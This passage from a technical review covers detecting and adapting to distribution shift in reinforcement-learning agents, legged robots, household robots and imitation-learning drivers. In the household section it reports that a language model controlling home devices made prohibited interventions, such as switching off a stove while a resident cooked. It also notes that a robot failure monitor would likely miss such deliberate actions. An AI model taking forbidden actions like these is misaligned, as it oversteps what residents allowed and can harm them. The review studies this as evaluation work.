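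Four of the eight alterations change the observation mechanism. A sensor picks up random noise, drops to zero, multiplies its readings by a constant, or drifts further from the truth with every step. The other four change the transition dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, or a different body, such as a heavier pole or weaker motors. Danesh and Fern chose alterations mild enough that the controller didn't fall or crash immediately, since a crash is trivial to detect and a warning by then is useless.

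Every detector in these experiments gives each time step an *anomaly score*. The *AUC* (area under the ROC curve) measures how well the scores separate altered steps from normal ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which an alarm sounds, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. For the alarm itself, Danesh and Fern report the detection delay in steps and the false alarm rate, which they define as the share of normal steps on which the alarm sounds.

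Other researchers count false alarms per run, or give the average time until the first one, and the unit makes a large difference. If 1% of normal 200-step runs contain a false alarm, that is one such run in every 20,000 steps, whereas a false alarm rate of 1% per step means two false alarms per run on average.

### Turning scores into an alarm

The simplest alarm sounds whenever a single score passes a threshold. This wastes information, because a small shift may raise every score a little without ever producing a striking one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) describes, it is equivalent to keeping a running total

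S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

and raising the alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. Here x_t is the latest reading, and p₀ and p₁ are its probability densities before and after the change. A reading that is more probable after the change raises the total. The floor at zero stops a long normal period from building up a credit that a real change would first have to pay off.

Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 1. If the readings are normally distributed, the log-likelihood ratio for a reading x is x − 0.5. These values are added to a running total, which is reset to 0 whenever it would become negative. Readings of 0.2, −0.7 and 1.1 take the total to 0, 0 and 0.6. If 1.4, 0.3 and 1.9 follow, it goes to 1.5, 1.3 and 2.7.

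Before the change, the total loses 0.5 per step on average, so it stays near zero. Afterwards it gains 0.5 per step on average and reaches a threshold of 5 in about 10 steps. False alarms come from chance runs of high readings. Over any fixed stretch of normal readings, the product of the ratios p₁/p₀ averages exactly 1, so its probability of reaching e^h is at most e^(−h). The mean time between false alarms is at least e^h steps. The last column of the table gives the delay of an alarm that uses one reading at a time, with its threshold set to give one false alarm per 148 or 22,000 steps.

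| CUSUM threshold | CUSUM delay | Mean time between false alarms | Delay of the single-reading alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10 steps | at least about 148 steps | about 14 steps |
| 10 | about 20 steps | at least about 22,000 steps | about 550 steps |

Doubling the CUSUM threshold doubles the detection delay but squares the bound on the time between false alarms. Adding up the evidence hardly shortens the delay when false alarms can be frequent, but it cuts the delay from hundreds of steps to twenty when they have to be rare.

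*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first proof, in 1971, that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms must be rare. Any alarm whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least roughly ln γ / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each reading after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and ln γ units must accumulate before the alarm can sound. In the example, D is 0.5 and γ is 148, so the worst-case delay is at least about 5 / 0.5 = 10 steps. The worst case is taken over both the moment of the change and the readings before it, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the change comes.

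*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) restates a stronger result, that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion if successive readings are independent and both distributions are known. Machines in motion rarely meet these conditions. A leg's position at one step depends heavily on its position at the step before, and nobody knows in advance which fault will occur. If the mean in the example moved only to 0.5, the total would neither rise nor fall on average and would reach the threshold only through random fluctuations. The paper also proves a lower bound on the delay when "normal" covers a family of distributions. The bound depends on the member closest to the altered distribution. A robot that normally works on carpet, tiles and gravel will therefore take longer to detect a fault that produces readings similar to those from gravel.

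### Disagreement within an ensemble

An anomaly score can be computed from the controller itself. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained several copies of the same network from different random starting weights. Each copy estimates how much future reward each action will bring. These estimates should be similar where training data was plentiful but may differ where it was scarce, so their standard deviation serves as the score.

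The method worked well on CartPole when the pole was four times its usual length, averaging an AUC of 0.88 over five trials. On a swinging pendulum, the two reported versions of the method scored only 0.57 and 0.60, little better than chance. Larger alterations weren't always easier to detect, perhaps because copies of a network can agree on a wrong answer. In the video game Pong, the ensemble's best AUC was 0.91 for moderately blurred images and 0.84 for severely blurred ones, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.63 as the images became more coarsely pixelated.

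Changes in physics pose a more basic problem for this score. If gravity increases while the pole is at an ordinary angle, the observation is still ordinary and all the copies agree on what to do. Only what happens next is unfamiliar. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) tested UBOOD, a detector that also scores the uncertainty of the controller's own network, on machines whose physical parameters had changed. UBOOD got AUCs between 0.58 and 0.67 on three of them. On Ant it got 0.38, which is worse than guessing and means the network was generally less uncertain after the change than before.

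### Errors in predicting the next observation

A separate model can instead learn what normally happens next. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this kind of monitor as a safety wrapper that checks whether observed behaviour is consistent with behaviour learned in training. Danesh and Fern built a monitor of this kind.

1. Train five recurrent networks on the normal runs to predict the next observation from the earlier ones. A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step.
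2. At each step, draw eight possible next observations from each network. Drawing several allows for movements that are partly random even in a healthy machine.
3. When the real observation arrives, average its distance from all 40 predictions. This average is the anomaly score.
4. Feed the scores into a CUSUM alarm.

Both the memory and the ensemble improved detection. On Acrobot the AUC was 0.89 with both, 0.78 without the memory, and 0.82 with one network instead of five. Predicting further ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, since the drift barely shows from one step to the next, but it made a sensor that had dropped to zero harder to detect. It also adds to the detection delay, because a prediction for ten steps ahead can't be checked until ten steps later.

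Danesh and Fern compared this detector with three simpler predictors. Averaged over the four, the AUC across the machines was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The average detection delay was 5 to 7.5 steps, but false alarms occurred on 9% to 18% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern conclude that practical use would require a false-alarm rate orders of magnitude lower.

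These false alarms also make the delays less impressive. On CartPole, the average false alarm rate was 18%, and the average delays were 6.5 and 6.8 steps. An alarm that sounded at random on 18% of steps would go off about 5.6 steps after a change, on average. The comparison is rough because real alarms tend to cluster, but delays are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

A later detector, PEDM, also uses an ensemble of prediction models, but gives them the controller's action as well as the current state. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, treated it as the state of the art and tested it on two machines. When they severely altered CartPole's dynamics, PEDM's AUC was at least 0.90, and a CUSUM alarm using its scores took one to three steps to sound. On Reacher, a simulated arm, PEDM's AUC for a severe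 outside force was 0.98, but the alarm almost never sounded before the run ended, evidently because the scores' running total stayed below the threshold.

### Noise that changes its pattern

Dust on a camera lens produces the same error in every image, whereas most tests had used errors that were independent from one step to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues designed a harder test around this difference. They trained controllers with random noise already present, so that noise was normal. At a random moment in each test run, the noise became correlated over time:

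Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here Y is the noise, ε is a new random value at each step, and φ sets how much of the previous step's noise carries over (0.95 in their illustrations). In a second version, the noise at each step depends on the noise two steps earlier. They kept the magnitude of the noise constant, so only its pattern changed. In one group of tests they added the noise to the observations, and in another to the machine's actual state, which alters the dynamics.

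A model that predicts one step at a time detects little here, because no single error is larger than before. PEDM's AUC averaged 0.59 for observation noise and 0.57 for state noise.

Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, uses statistics instead of prediction. It computes 794 statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring readings. Each sensor has its own *isolation forest*, which scores how unusual these statistics are. The forest repeatedly cuts the data at random values and counts how many cuts it takes to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points take fewer cuts to separate. DEXTER then averages the scores across sensors.

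Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics to two. The first is the mean of the ten readings, and the second measures how similar the last reading is to the other nine:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ_i (x_last − x_i)²

The constants s and σ set how sharply the similarity falls as the readings move apart, and σ needs tuning on a separate set of runs. The isolation forests work as they do in DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

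Neither statistic depends on the order of the other nine readings, and Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why the statistics detect correlation over time. A calculation on the noise alone suggests an answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated, the errors partly cancel, and the mean of ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.32. With φ = 0.95, the errors mostly have the same sign, and the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92. The expected value of d falls from 18 to about 4, because the last reading now resembles its neighbours. Both statistics therefore change a lot. Correlation only across every second step should have a weaker effect, and for noise in the observations, DEEDEE's AUC was indeed lower in that version in all six comparisons.

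The table gives mean AUCs calculated from the results that Aljaafari and colleagues report. The first two rows cover CartPole and Reacher. The last two cover older tests on Reacher, with changes such as a different body mass or an outside force.

| | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
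| Minor physical alterations | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe physical alterations | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

PEDM is far better at detecting severe alterations but close to useless for correlated noise. (Nasvytis and colleagues report lower values for DEXTER on the body-mass tests, which would reduce its last two averages to 0.73 and 0.68.) The window-based detectors are also slower because the window has to fill with altered readings. On CartPole's severe alterations, DEXTER took at least 50 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM took one to three. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which seems right, although each added detector also adds its false alarms.

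The results do not yet show that two statistics are enough. On Reacher, DEEDEE's AUC was identical for minor and severe versions of four of the five physical alterations, which would be strange if the detector were responding to the alteration itself. The machines are also simple, and Aljaafari and colleagues warn that on a machine with many sensors, averaging over them could hide a fault in one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) is a more recent benchmark framework for comparing such detectors.

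DEXTER's alarm also differs from textbook CUSUM in that it subtracts only the average normal score from each new score, so the total doesn't tend to fall during normal operation. In the worked example, this would be like adding x instead of x − 0.5, and a threshold of 10 would give a false alarm about every hundred steps instead of every 22,000. Nasvytis and colleagues compensate by setting the threshold so that only 1% of held-out normal runs trigger it. That rate applies to runs of about the same length, so a robot that works all day would need a different threshold.

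### A guarantee of detection

All these thresholds are set by tuning, whereas Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, each of which compresses the machine's next state into a short code and rebuilds it, given the current state. The autoencoders rebuild common transitions accurately and rare ones badly, so the rebuilding error is the anomaly score. The researchers collect and sort these errors from normal runs, then use conformal prediction to turn them into a threshold with a stated error rate.

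The user picks a fraction δ, and the threshold is the normal error that far up the sorted list. The alarm sounds if all five errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning the alarm detects that share of altered transitions.

With δ = 0.05, the threshold lies below 95% of normal errors, so normal transitions exceed it 95% of the time on any one network. Altered transitions exceed it at least that often, provided that their errors are at least as large as normal ones. Requiring all five networks' errors to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, to 77% of normal steps if the networks err independently (0.95⁵), but it reduces the guaranteed detection rate in the same way. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they leave improving it to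 later work.

Because the calibration uses only normal runs, it can establish how often normal steps exceed a threshold, but estimating how often altered steps do requires an assumption about what alterations look like. The more usual approach is to place the threshold near the top of the normal errors, which limits false alarms to a chosen rate but doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

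The scores are good, even if one doubts the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes on each of four machines, and in half of the episodes they changed physical parameters or randomly disturbed the controller's actions. Their method's average AUC for these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81 on each machine, higher than that of PEDM and DEXTER on all four. For disturbed actions alone, DEXTER did better on three of the four. Some of the new parameter values could be close to the originals, so some altered episodes were probably almost impossible to tell from normal ones.

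### What observations cannot reveal

Some shifts cannot be detected from observations, whatever the detector. In their taxonomy, Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can be on the left or the right. At first, 70% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera shows the correct side. Then the share that begin on the left falls to 30%, and at the same time someone mirrors the camera. The agent now starts on the right 70% of the time, but the camera shows it on the left, so "left" still appears with probability 0.7. The distribution of initial states and the observation mechanism have both changed, but the distribution of images is the same.

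The shift can show once the agent moves, because it steps right and the image shows it stepping left. A detector like PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, will make a wrong prediction at the first step. A detector that records only observations may take much longer to detect the shift, because movements in both directions are common in normal runs. This is a reason to include actions in the monitor, and perhaps to have a machine make a small test movement before it starts work.

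Learning theorists have asked more broadly whether a detector trained only on normal data can learn to recognise kinds of data it has never seen. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this for classifiers. They find a condition that any learnable case must satisfy and use it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several scenarios. They also note that the assumptions behind these results may not hold in some practical situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Roughly, the weaker definition lets the amount of data needed depend on the case, instead of requiring one amount that suffices for every case. A designer who doesn't know which case applies therefore still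 doesn't know how much data is enough. Neither result is specifically about agents, whose actions help to produce the data.

### Harmless novelty and harmful familiarity

These scores measure how different a step is from training, not how much reward the agent loses. On all seven machines in Danesh and Fern's tests, changed dynamics reduced reward more on average than sensor faults did and were harder to detect. Sensor faults reduced the CartPole controller's reward by 10% to 15%, and the main detector distinguished them from normal running with an AUC of 0.98. Changed dynamics reduced Ant's reward by about 40%, but the AUC was 0.78. One of those changes was a rise in gravity of at most 7%.

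Sensor faults are easier to detect than small changes in gravity partly because of the sizes the experimenters chose, such as multiplying a sensor's readings by ten on Acrobot. But the difference also has a general cause. A sensor fault directly changes the numbers that the detector compares, while a small change in gravity leaves each reading plausible and the machine slightly off balance for the rest of the run.

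Most benchmarks can't show how well a detector recognises harm. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested detectors only on altered versions in which the controller failed, so every alarm on an altered version was justified. Nasvytis and colleagues labelled their noise levels by how much reward a controller loses when trained with uncorrelated noise, rather than by the loss caused by the change the detectors had to find. A fairer test would include alterations that the controller handles easily and count alarms on them separately.

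The distinction matters most when an alarm triggers a drastic response. DEXTER's alarm stops the run, and Prashant and colleagues also end the episode when their detector fires. For a CartPole controller that still earns 85% to 90% of its reward with a faulty sensor, stopping may lose more reward than the fault does.

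## Walking robots on unfamiliar ground: adapting to the shift

Stopping is a poor fallback for a robot halfway down a slippery slope, because the robot has to keep its balance whether or not it detects a shift. Research on legged robots has therefore concentrated on adapting the way they walk.

Engineers usually train the policy in simulation, where falls do no damage and a desktop computer can run more than a billion steps in a day. The real robot faces different transition dynamics. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for the difference: the robot differs from its model, real terrain differs from simulated terrain, and simulators reproduce contact and soft ground poorly.

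### Training on a range of physical conditions

The standard preparation is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws physical properties at random from chosen ranges. Kumar and colleagues varied friction from 0.05 to 4.5, the load on the robot's back from 0 to 6 kg, and the strength of the motors by 10% either way. They also varied the robot's centre of mass and the settings of its joint controllers. The simulator redrew the values about every 2.5 seconds.

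If ξ is one draw of these properties, p(ξ) its probability and J(π, ξ) the expected total reward of policy π under it, training looks for the single policy that achieves

max_π Σ_ξ p(ξ) · J(π, ξ)

A policy trained this way tends to be cautious. Suppose a long stride gets a reward of 10 on ground with good grip and −50 on oil, where the robot falls, while a short stride gets 4 on either. If a fraction q of the training grounds is oily and the policy can't detect which kind it is on, the long stride's average reward is 10 − 60q. When q is above 10%, that average is below 4, so the best single policy takes short strides everywhere. At q = 20%, its average reward is 4, whereas a policy that could detect the oil would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

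*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of this caution in TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. In simulation, a policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg collapsed backwards under a 15 kg load. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kg stayed up, but it walked in a deep crouch, on its knees. Its success rate was zero because success required walking upright.

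### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The example of the two strides suggests having the policy infer what ground it is on. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), by Kumar and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. **Give the policy the physical properties.** The simulator has exact values for everything it randomises. Seventeen of these numbers form a vector e: the load and its position (3), the strength of each motor (12), the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet.
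2. **Compress them.** A small network, the encoder μ, turns the 17 numbers into eight, z = μ(e). The policy receives z along with the robot's joint positions and speeds, its tilt, its foot contacts and its previous action, and sets target positions for the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z retains mainly what is useful for walking.
3. **Learn to estimate the compressed version.** A real robot has no access to e. But when the policy commands a joint to move, the actual movement differs from the command in a way that depends on the load, the grip and the motors. A second network, the adaptation module φ, therefore estimates z from the states and actions of the last half second. The simulator supplies the true z, so the module can learn by minimising the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖² of its estimate ẑ.
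4. **Run both on the robot.** The policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second. Neither network's weights change.

In the third step, the simulated robot walks with the module's own estimates of z while the module is learning. These estimates are poor at first, so the module learns to estimate z while the robot stumbles. This helps with robustness, because if the robot walked with the true z, the module would train only on smooth walking.

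The module doesn't have to identify the physical conditions correctly. A heavier load and weaker motors might slow the legs in the same way, and if they call for the same response, the module doesn't need to distinguish them. In simulation, with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges and changing about once a second, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A version that estimated the 17 original numbers succeeded in 56.5%, and plain domain randomisation in 62.4%. The policy with the true z succeeded in 76.2%, so the module's estimation errors lowered the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

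Kumar and colleagues ran the real trials on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. Indoors, RMA succeeded in 80% of trials that required stepping down 15 cm and in all trials on foam and a mattress, while the manufacturer's controller failed on uneven foam. With RMA, the robot carried up to 12 kg, twice the largest load in training, with a high success rate. With loads above 8 kg, the robot without the adaptation module rarely fell, but it didn't move forward.

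Outdoors, the robot walked on sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles. Its training had included neither stairs nor sinking ground.

These results are impressive, but the indoor figures come from only five trials per task, and four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 99%. To protect the robot, the researchers stopped testing a method after two trials if it failed badly, and they compared RMA on the real robot only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA without its adaptation module. The evidence that RMA outperforms plain domain randomisation therefore comes only from simulations.

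In one recording, the robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, and parts of the module's estimate ẑ changed as its feet began to slip. Those parts stayed changed after the robot recovered its normal rhythm, because the ground was still slippery. In effect the module detected the shift, though it raised no alarm and nobody measured its false alarm rate. The main limitation is that the robot is blind, so it can respond to a hole only after stepping into it. Sudden drops on stairs, or rocks that obstructed several legs at once, sometimes made it fall.

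### Longer memory and a view of the ground ahead

A robot with half a second of memory can detect oil underfoot but can't learn from a fall. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the memory to as much as 18 seconds and retained it across falls. They also randomised the robot's body, training one policy on computer-generated designs with two or four legs, with or without wheels.

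Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots it had not trained on. It covered 96% of the distance to its goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Policies trained for each robot averaged 99%. In tests on real robots, they locked one robot's knee, and the policy learned to walk on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it switched to walking. In harder cases the robot fell at first but did better on later attempts, even though the policy's weights did not change.

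Robots adapt fastest when a fixed policy infers the situation from recent experience. This takes between a fraction of a second and several seconds, and needs only the data that the robot produces as it moves. The policy can't lose old skills, because its weights don't change. But it can respond well only to situations that resemble something in training, and the robot may fall before its history contains enough evidence. The memory is also temporary, so a robot with a locked knee would presumably have to discover the fault again after standing still for a minute.

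With cameras and laser scanners, a robot relies less on stumbling to detect a change in the ground. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid that maps the ground ahead. The robot crossed a 0.55 m gap and came down a 0.6 m drop, both outside its training range, and slowed down before each. The suggested reason it slowed at the gap is that the map was uncertain there. If that is right, this caution is more useful than that of a domain-randomised policy, because it appears only where the ground is uncertain.

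Even with better sensing, a policy that does well in simulation can fail on real ground. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot with a laser scanner, one of them trained to save energy. The other policy mastered harder terrain in simulation, but on a real course with steps of 10 and 20 cm and a ramp down, it failed all five trials, while the energy-saving policy completed four.

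### Changing the weights on the robot

If a change is too large for a fixed policy, the robot can keep learning. *SHOES* (2026) tests this with a four-legged robot fitted with shoes to cross a slotted surface. With shoes on and its policy unchanged, the robot walked backwards at only a third of the commanded speed. Fine-tuning the policy on the robot restored the speed. The robot then did better in this test than it had with bare feet and the original policy, probably because the fine-tuning also corrected some errors left over from simulation.

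This kind of adaptation can produce behaviour that no setting of the old policy would, but it is slower and needs repeated attempts. An older method that Kumar and colleagues used for comparison gives an idea of how long repeated attempts can take. It kept the weights fixed and searched for a better z by trial and error in the new conditions, which took 40,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes of walking. It succeeded in only 41.7% of the simulated runs because the conditions kept changing before it finished.

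Learning on new ground can also damage the robot. Kumar and colleagues consider that collecting even three to five minutes of data may be infeasible on rocky ground, since a robot whose policy can't yet walk there will fall often.

The less visible danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old skills. The same weights control walking with and without shoes, so an update that improves one can worsen the other, and the robot won't experience the loss while the shoes stay on. Engineers can keep a copy of the old weights, which requires a reliable way to tell when to switch back. They can also mix old experience into the new training, which requires stored data or a simulator that still represents the old conditions well.

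### Collecting data and retraining

A third approach separates data collection from learning. The robot gathers data under the new conditions, engineers retrain the policy on a computer, and the robot runs the new version with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues did this for the TRON 1 robot with a 15 kg load, and again for ground covered in oil.

They collected about 30 minutes of data for each condition and used it to adjust a learned model of the robot's dynamics, a network that predicts the robot's next readings from its recent readings and actions. They then retrained the policy inside this model. The original policy had failed all five real trials in each condition. The retrained policies succeeded in 80% of trials with the load and in all trials on oil.

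The fuller comparison took place in a simulator, where each figure is the percentage of ten-second segments that the robot completed.

| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, narrow range | 3 | 54 |
| Domain randomisation, wide range | 0 | 0 |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70 | 95 |
| System identification | 96 | 0 |
| Retraining in the learned model | 97 | 99 |

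System identification estimates the simulator's physical parameters from the data and then trains a policy with them. It worked for the load, but on slippery ground it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed. RMA did fairly well without any data from the new conditions, although its result with the load varied widely between training runs. If thirty minutes of data are unavailable, RMA may well be the best choice in the table.

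Where a learned model has little data, it can predict steady walking for a policy that would fall over, and training will then steer the policy towards that error. Dai and colleagues observed this when all the data came from one well-trained policy and so contained only good walking. To test the effect of variety, they kept the amount of data at 40,000 steps and changed the number of policies that produced it. The normalised return after retraining was 0.15 with one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. On the real robot, they used 20 policies.

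They added two further safeguards. The model has several prediction heads, and the policy loses reward where they disagree. On slippery ground in simulation, removing this penalty cut the success rate from 94% to 78%, and making it ten times larger cut the rate to 60% because the policy hardly explored. They also limited each practice run inside the model to two seconds. With 20-second runs, prediction errors accumulated and the success rate fell to 13%.

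The robot still has to collect data under conditions it can't yet handle. The original policy failed every real trial, so the half-hour of collection probably included many falls. Dai and colleagues reduced the danger by using policies from late in training with moderate noise, and they name safer collection as future work. Retraining may also cause forgetting. They tested each retrained policy only under the condition it was retrained for, so it is unknown how well the policy for a 15 kg load walks once the load is removed.

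### Scoring an adaptation

Success rates before and after a change don't show how long the recovery took or whether it was complete. For agents that keep learning, Wibowo and colleagues propose a *shift adaptation score* that combines these aspects. Performance is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score then uses the following quantities:

- Z_pre and Z_post, the average performance in a window before the change and a window after it
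- Z_end, the performance at the end of the later window
- T, the recovery time, which runs from the change until performance has passed its lowest point and reached a set target
- G, the recovery gain, which is Z_end minus the lowest performance after the change

If the agent never reaches the target, T equals H, the length of the later window. If performance never falls below Z_pre, or never below the target, T is zero. The first two averages are combined into

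Z_final = Z_post + w · (Z_pre − Z_post), where w = (1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)

and the score is

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H) · (1 − G) · (1 − Z_end)]

The numerator rewards good performance over the whole window and at its end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, most heavily when the agent is also performing poorly at the end of the window.

In the gridworld experiments, where learning continued after each change, the DQN agents averaged 0.958 before the obstacles began to move and 0.804 afterwards. They ended at 0.912, 0.252 above their lowest point, and took 91 of the 150 episodes to recover to the target of 0.9. These results give a Z_final of about 0.83, a numerator of 0.87 and a denominator of 1.04, for a score of 0.84. The table shows the average scores for all the changes.

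| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Policy implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

As with the success rates from the same runs, the ranking depends on which component is changed, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. DQN scores highest when the dynamics or the reward changes, A2C when the starting positions change, and PPO in the other two cases.

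The third row shows a weakness of the score, which penalises DQN partly for having done well before the rounding of action values began. After it began, DQN succeeded more often than PPO on average (87% against 81%), but PPO scores slightly higher because it recovered faster. PPO had succeeded in only 73% of episodes before the change and mostly stayed above that level, so it had little to recover from. DQN had succeeded in 96% and had to get back to 90%.

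Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of a change separately, but their success rates hide it because each is an average over the last 50 episodes. One episode can therefore move a rate by at most 0.02. DQN's measured immediate loss was 0.016 when the view shifted, although its performance later fell to 0.17.

The score also does not measure forgetting, because both windows surround a single change. Restoring the old conditions after the agent has adapted, and scoring that change too, would help show what it had forgotten.

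### Robots guided by images and instructions in unfamiliar homes

A household robot must handle unfamiliar objects and rooms as well as unfamiliar ground. Many current systems use a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Physical Intelligence reports that its model π0.5 generalises meaningfully to entirely new environments, but calls it "far from perfect". In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), π0.5 completed 13.5% of complex tasks. It often got well into a task and failed near the end, and its partial-credit score was 0.44 out of 1.

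Tests on real robots are expensive, and one laboratory offers limited variety. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions compare seven general-purpose policies in more than 600 paired episodes. They found that this distributed testing ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site.

Simulated homes let researchers change the surroundings while keeping the tasks the same. In *HomeLoop* (2026), the language model Gemma controls a robot that works with a house's connected devices. The benchmark tested Gemma on 174 combinations of task and home across ten additional homes, including only combinations that a scripted program could complete. Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main house.

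Gemma also made a different kind of error in the new homes. It made prohibited interventions in 15 episodes, compared with none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the task was tested, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. The lower success rate alone would not have revealed these errors, and neither would a test in the main house.

*LIVIN* (2026) tests a humanoid robot in digital copies of 30 lived-in homes. Ψ0, a model built for humanoids, completed none of the 35 tasks without extra training. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had the highest success rate in all four groups of tasks. Specialised robot training evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer to a new home.

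Results like these don't show which feature of a new home lowers performance. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) changes one feature at a time in simulated household tasks and pairs each altered run with an unaltered one. The policy succeeded in 59 of 80 unaltered runs, 57 under the strongest lighting change, and only 44 at the middle setting for camera rotation. The pairs also show how much outcomes vary by chance, since the lighting change turned ten successes into failures and eight failures into successes.

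A monitor that runs alongside the policy could stop the robot or call for help. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) counts an alarm as false if the run ends in success, and measures the average time to an alarm in runs that fail. By this definition, a monitor should raise no alarm in an unfamiliar kitchen where the robot still succeeds, whereas a detector that responds to novelty alone might raise one.

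*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors a robot for two kinds of failure. It detects erratic behaviour from changes over time in the policy's distribution of actions, and it uses a vision-language model to judge whether a steadily moving robot is making progress. Neither check would be likely to stop a robot from switching off a stove smoothly and on purpose, since that is neither erratic nor a lack of progress.

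*ActProbe* (2026) takes a failure detector from simulation to a real laboratory. A vision-language-action policy trained on simulated kitchens controlled a two-armed humanoid, which had to put a yellow pear or a milk carton into a dish. None of these objects had appeared in training, and each task had 12 trials. Conformal prediction set the detector's alarm threshold from simulated runs alone, with an error level of 15%. That level is guaranteed only if the real runs resemble the simulated ones, and they may not. The 24 real trials are too few to check it precisely.

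The detector in that experiment worked only from recordings, so the trials can't show whether acting on its alarms would have helped. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes testing this directly by restoring the robot and its policy to a saved state, trying the intervention that an alarm would trigger, and comparing the effort needed to complete the task from there. By this measure, a detector that correctly predicts a dropped carton gets little credit if its alarm comes too late for the robot to prevent the drop.

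## Drivers and planners that cause the shift themselves

In the cases so far, researchers changed something outside the agent by moving a coin, raising gravity or putting a robot in a different kitchen. An agent can also cause a shift by acting. A driver that learned by copying an expert drifts into positions the expert never occupied, and a planner that gives pedestrians more room changes how they walk. Tests on old recordings miss both shifts because the recordings show the world before the agent acted in it.

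### How small driving errors compound

*Imitation learning* trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats each recorded moment as a separate example, with the expert's view as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. Standard prediction methods assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that this assumption is false for a driver, whose actions affect what it sees next.

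Suppose a learner is trained on recordings of an expert who always drives near the middle of the lane. The learner steers slightly too far left and ends up half a metre off-centre. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so the learner is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further out. The road, car and camera are the same as in the recordings, but the change of driver changes which states occur.

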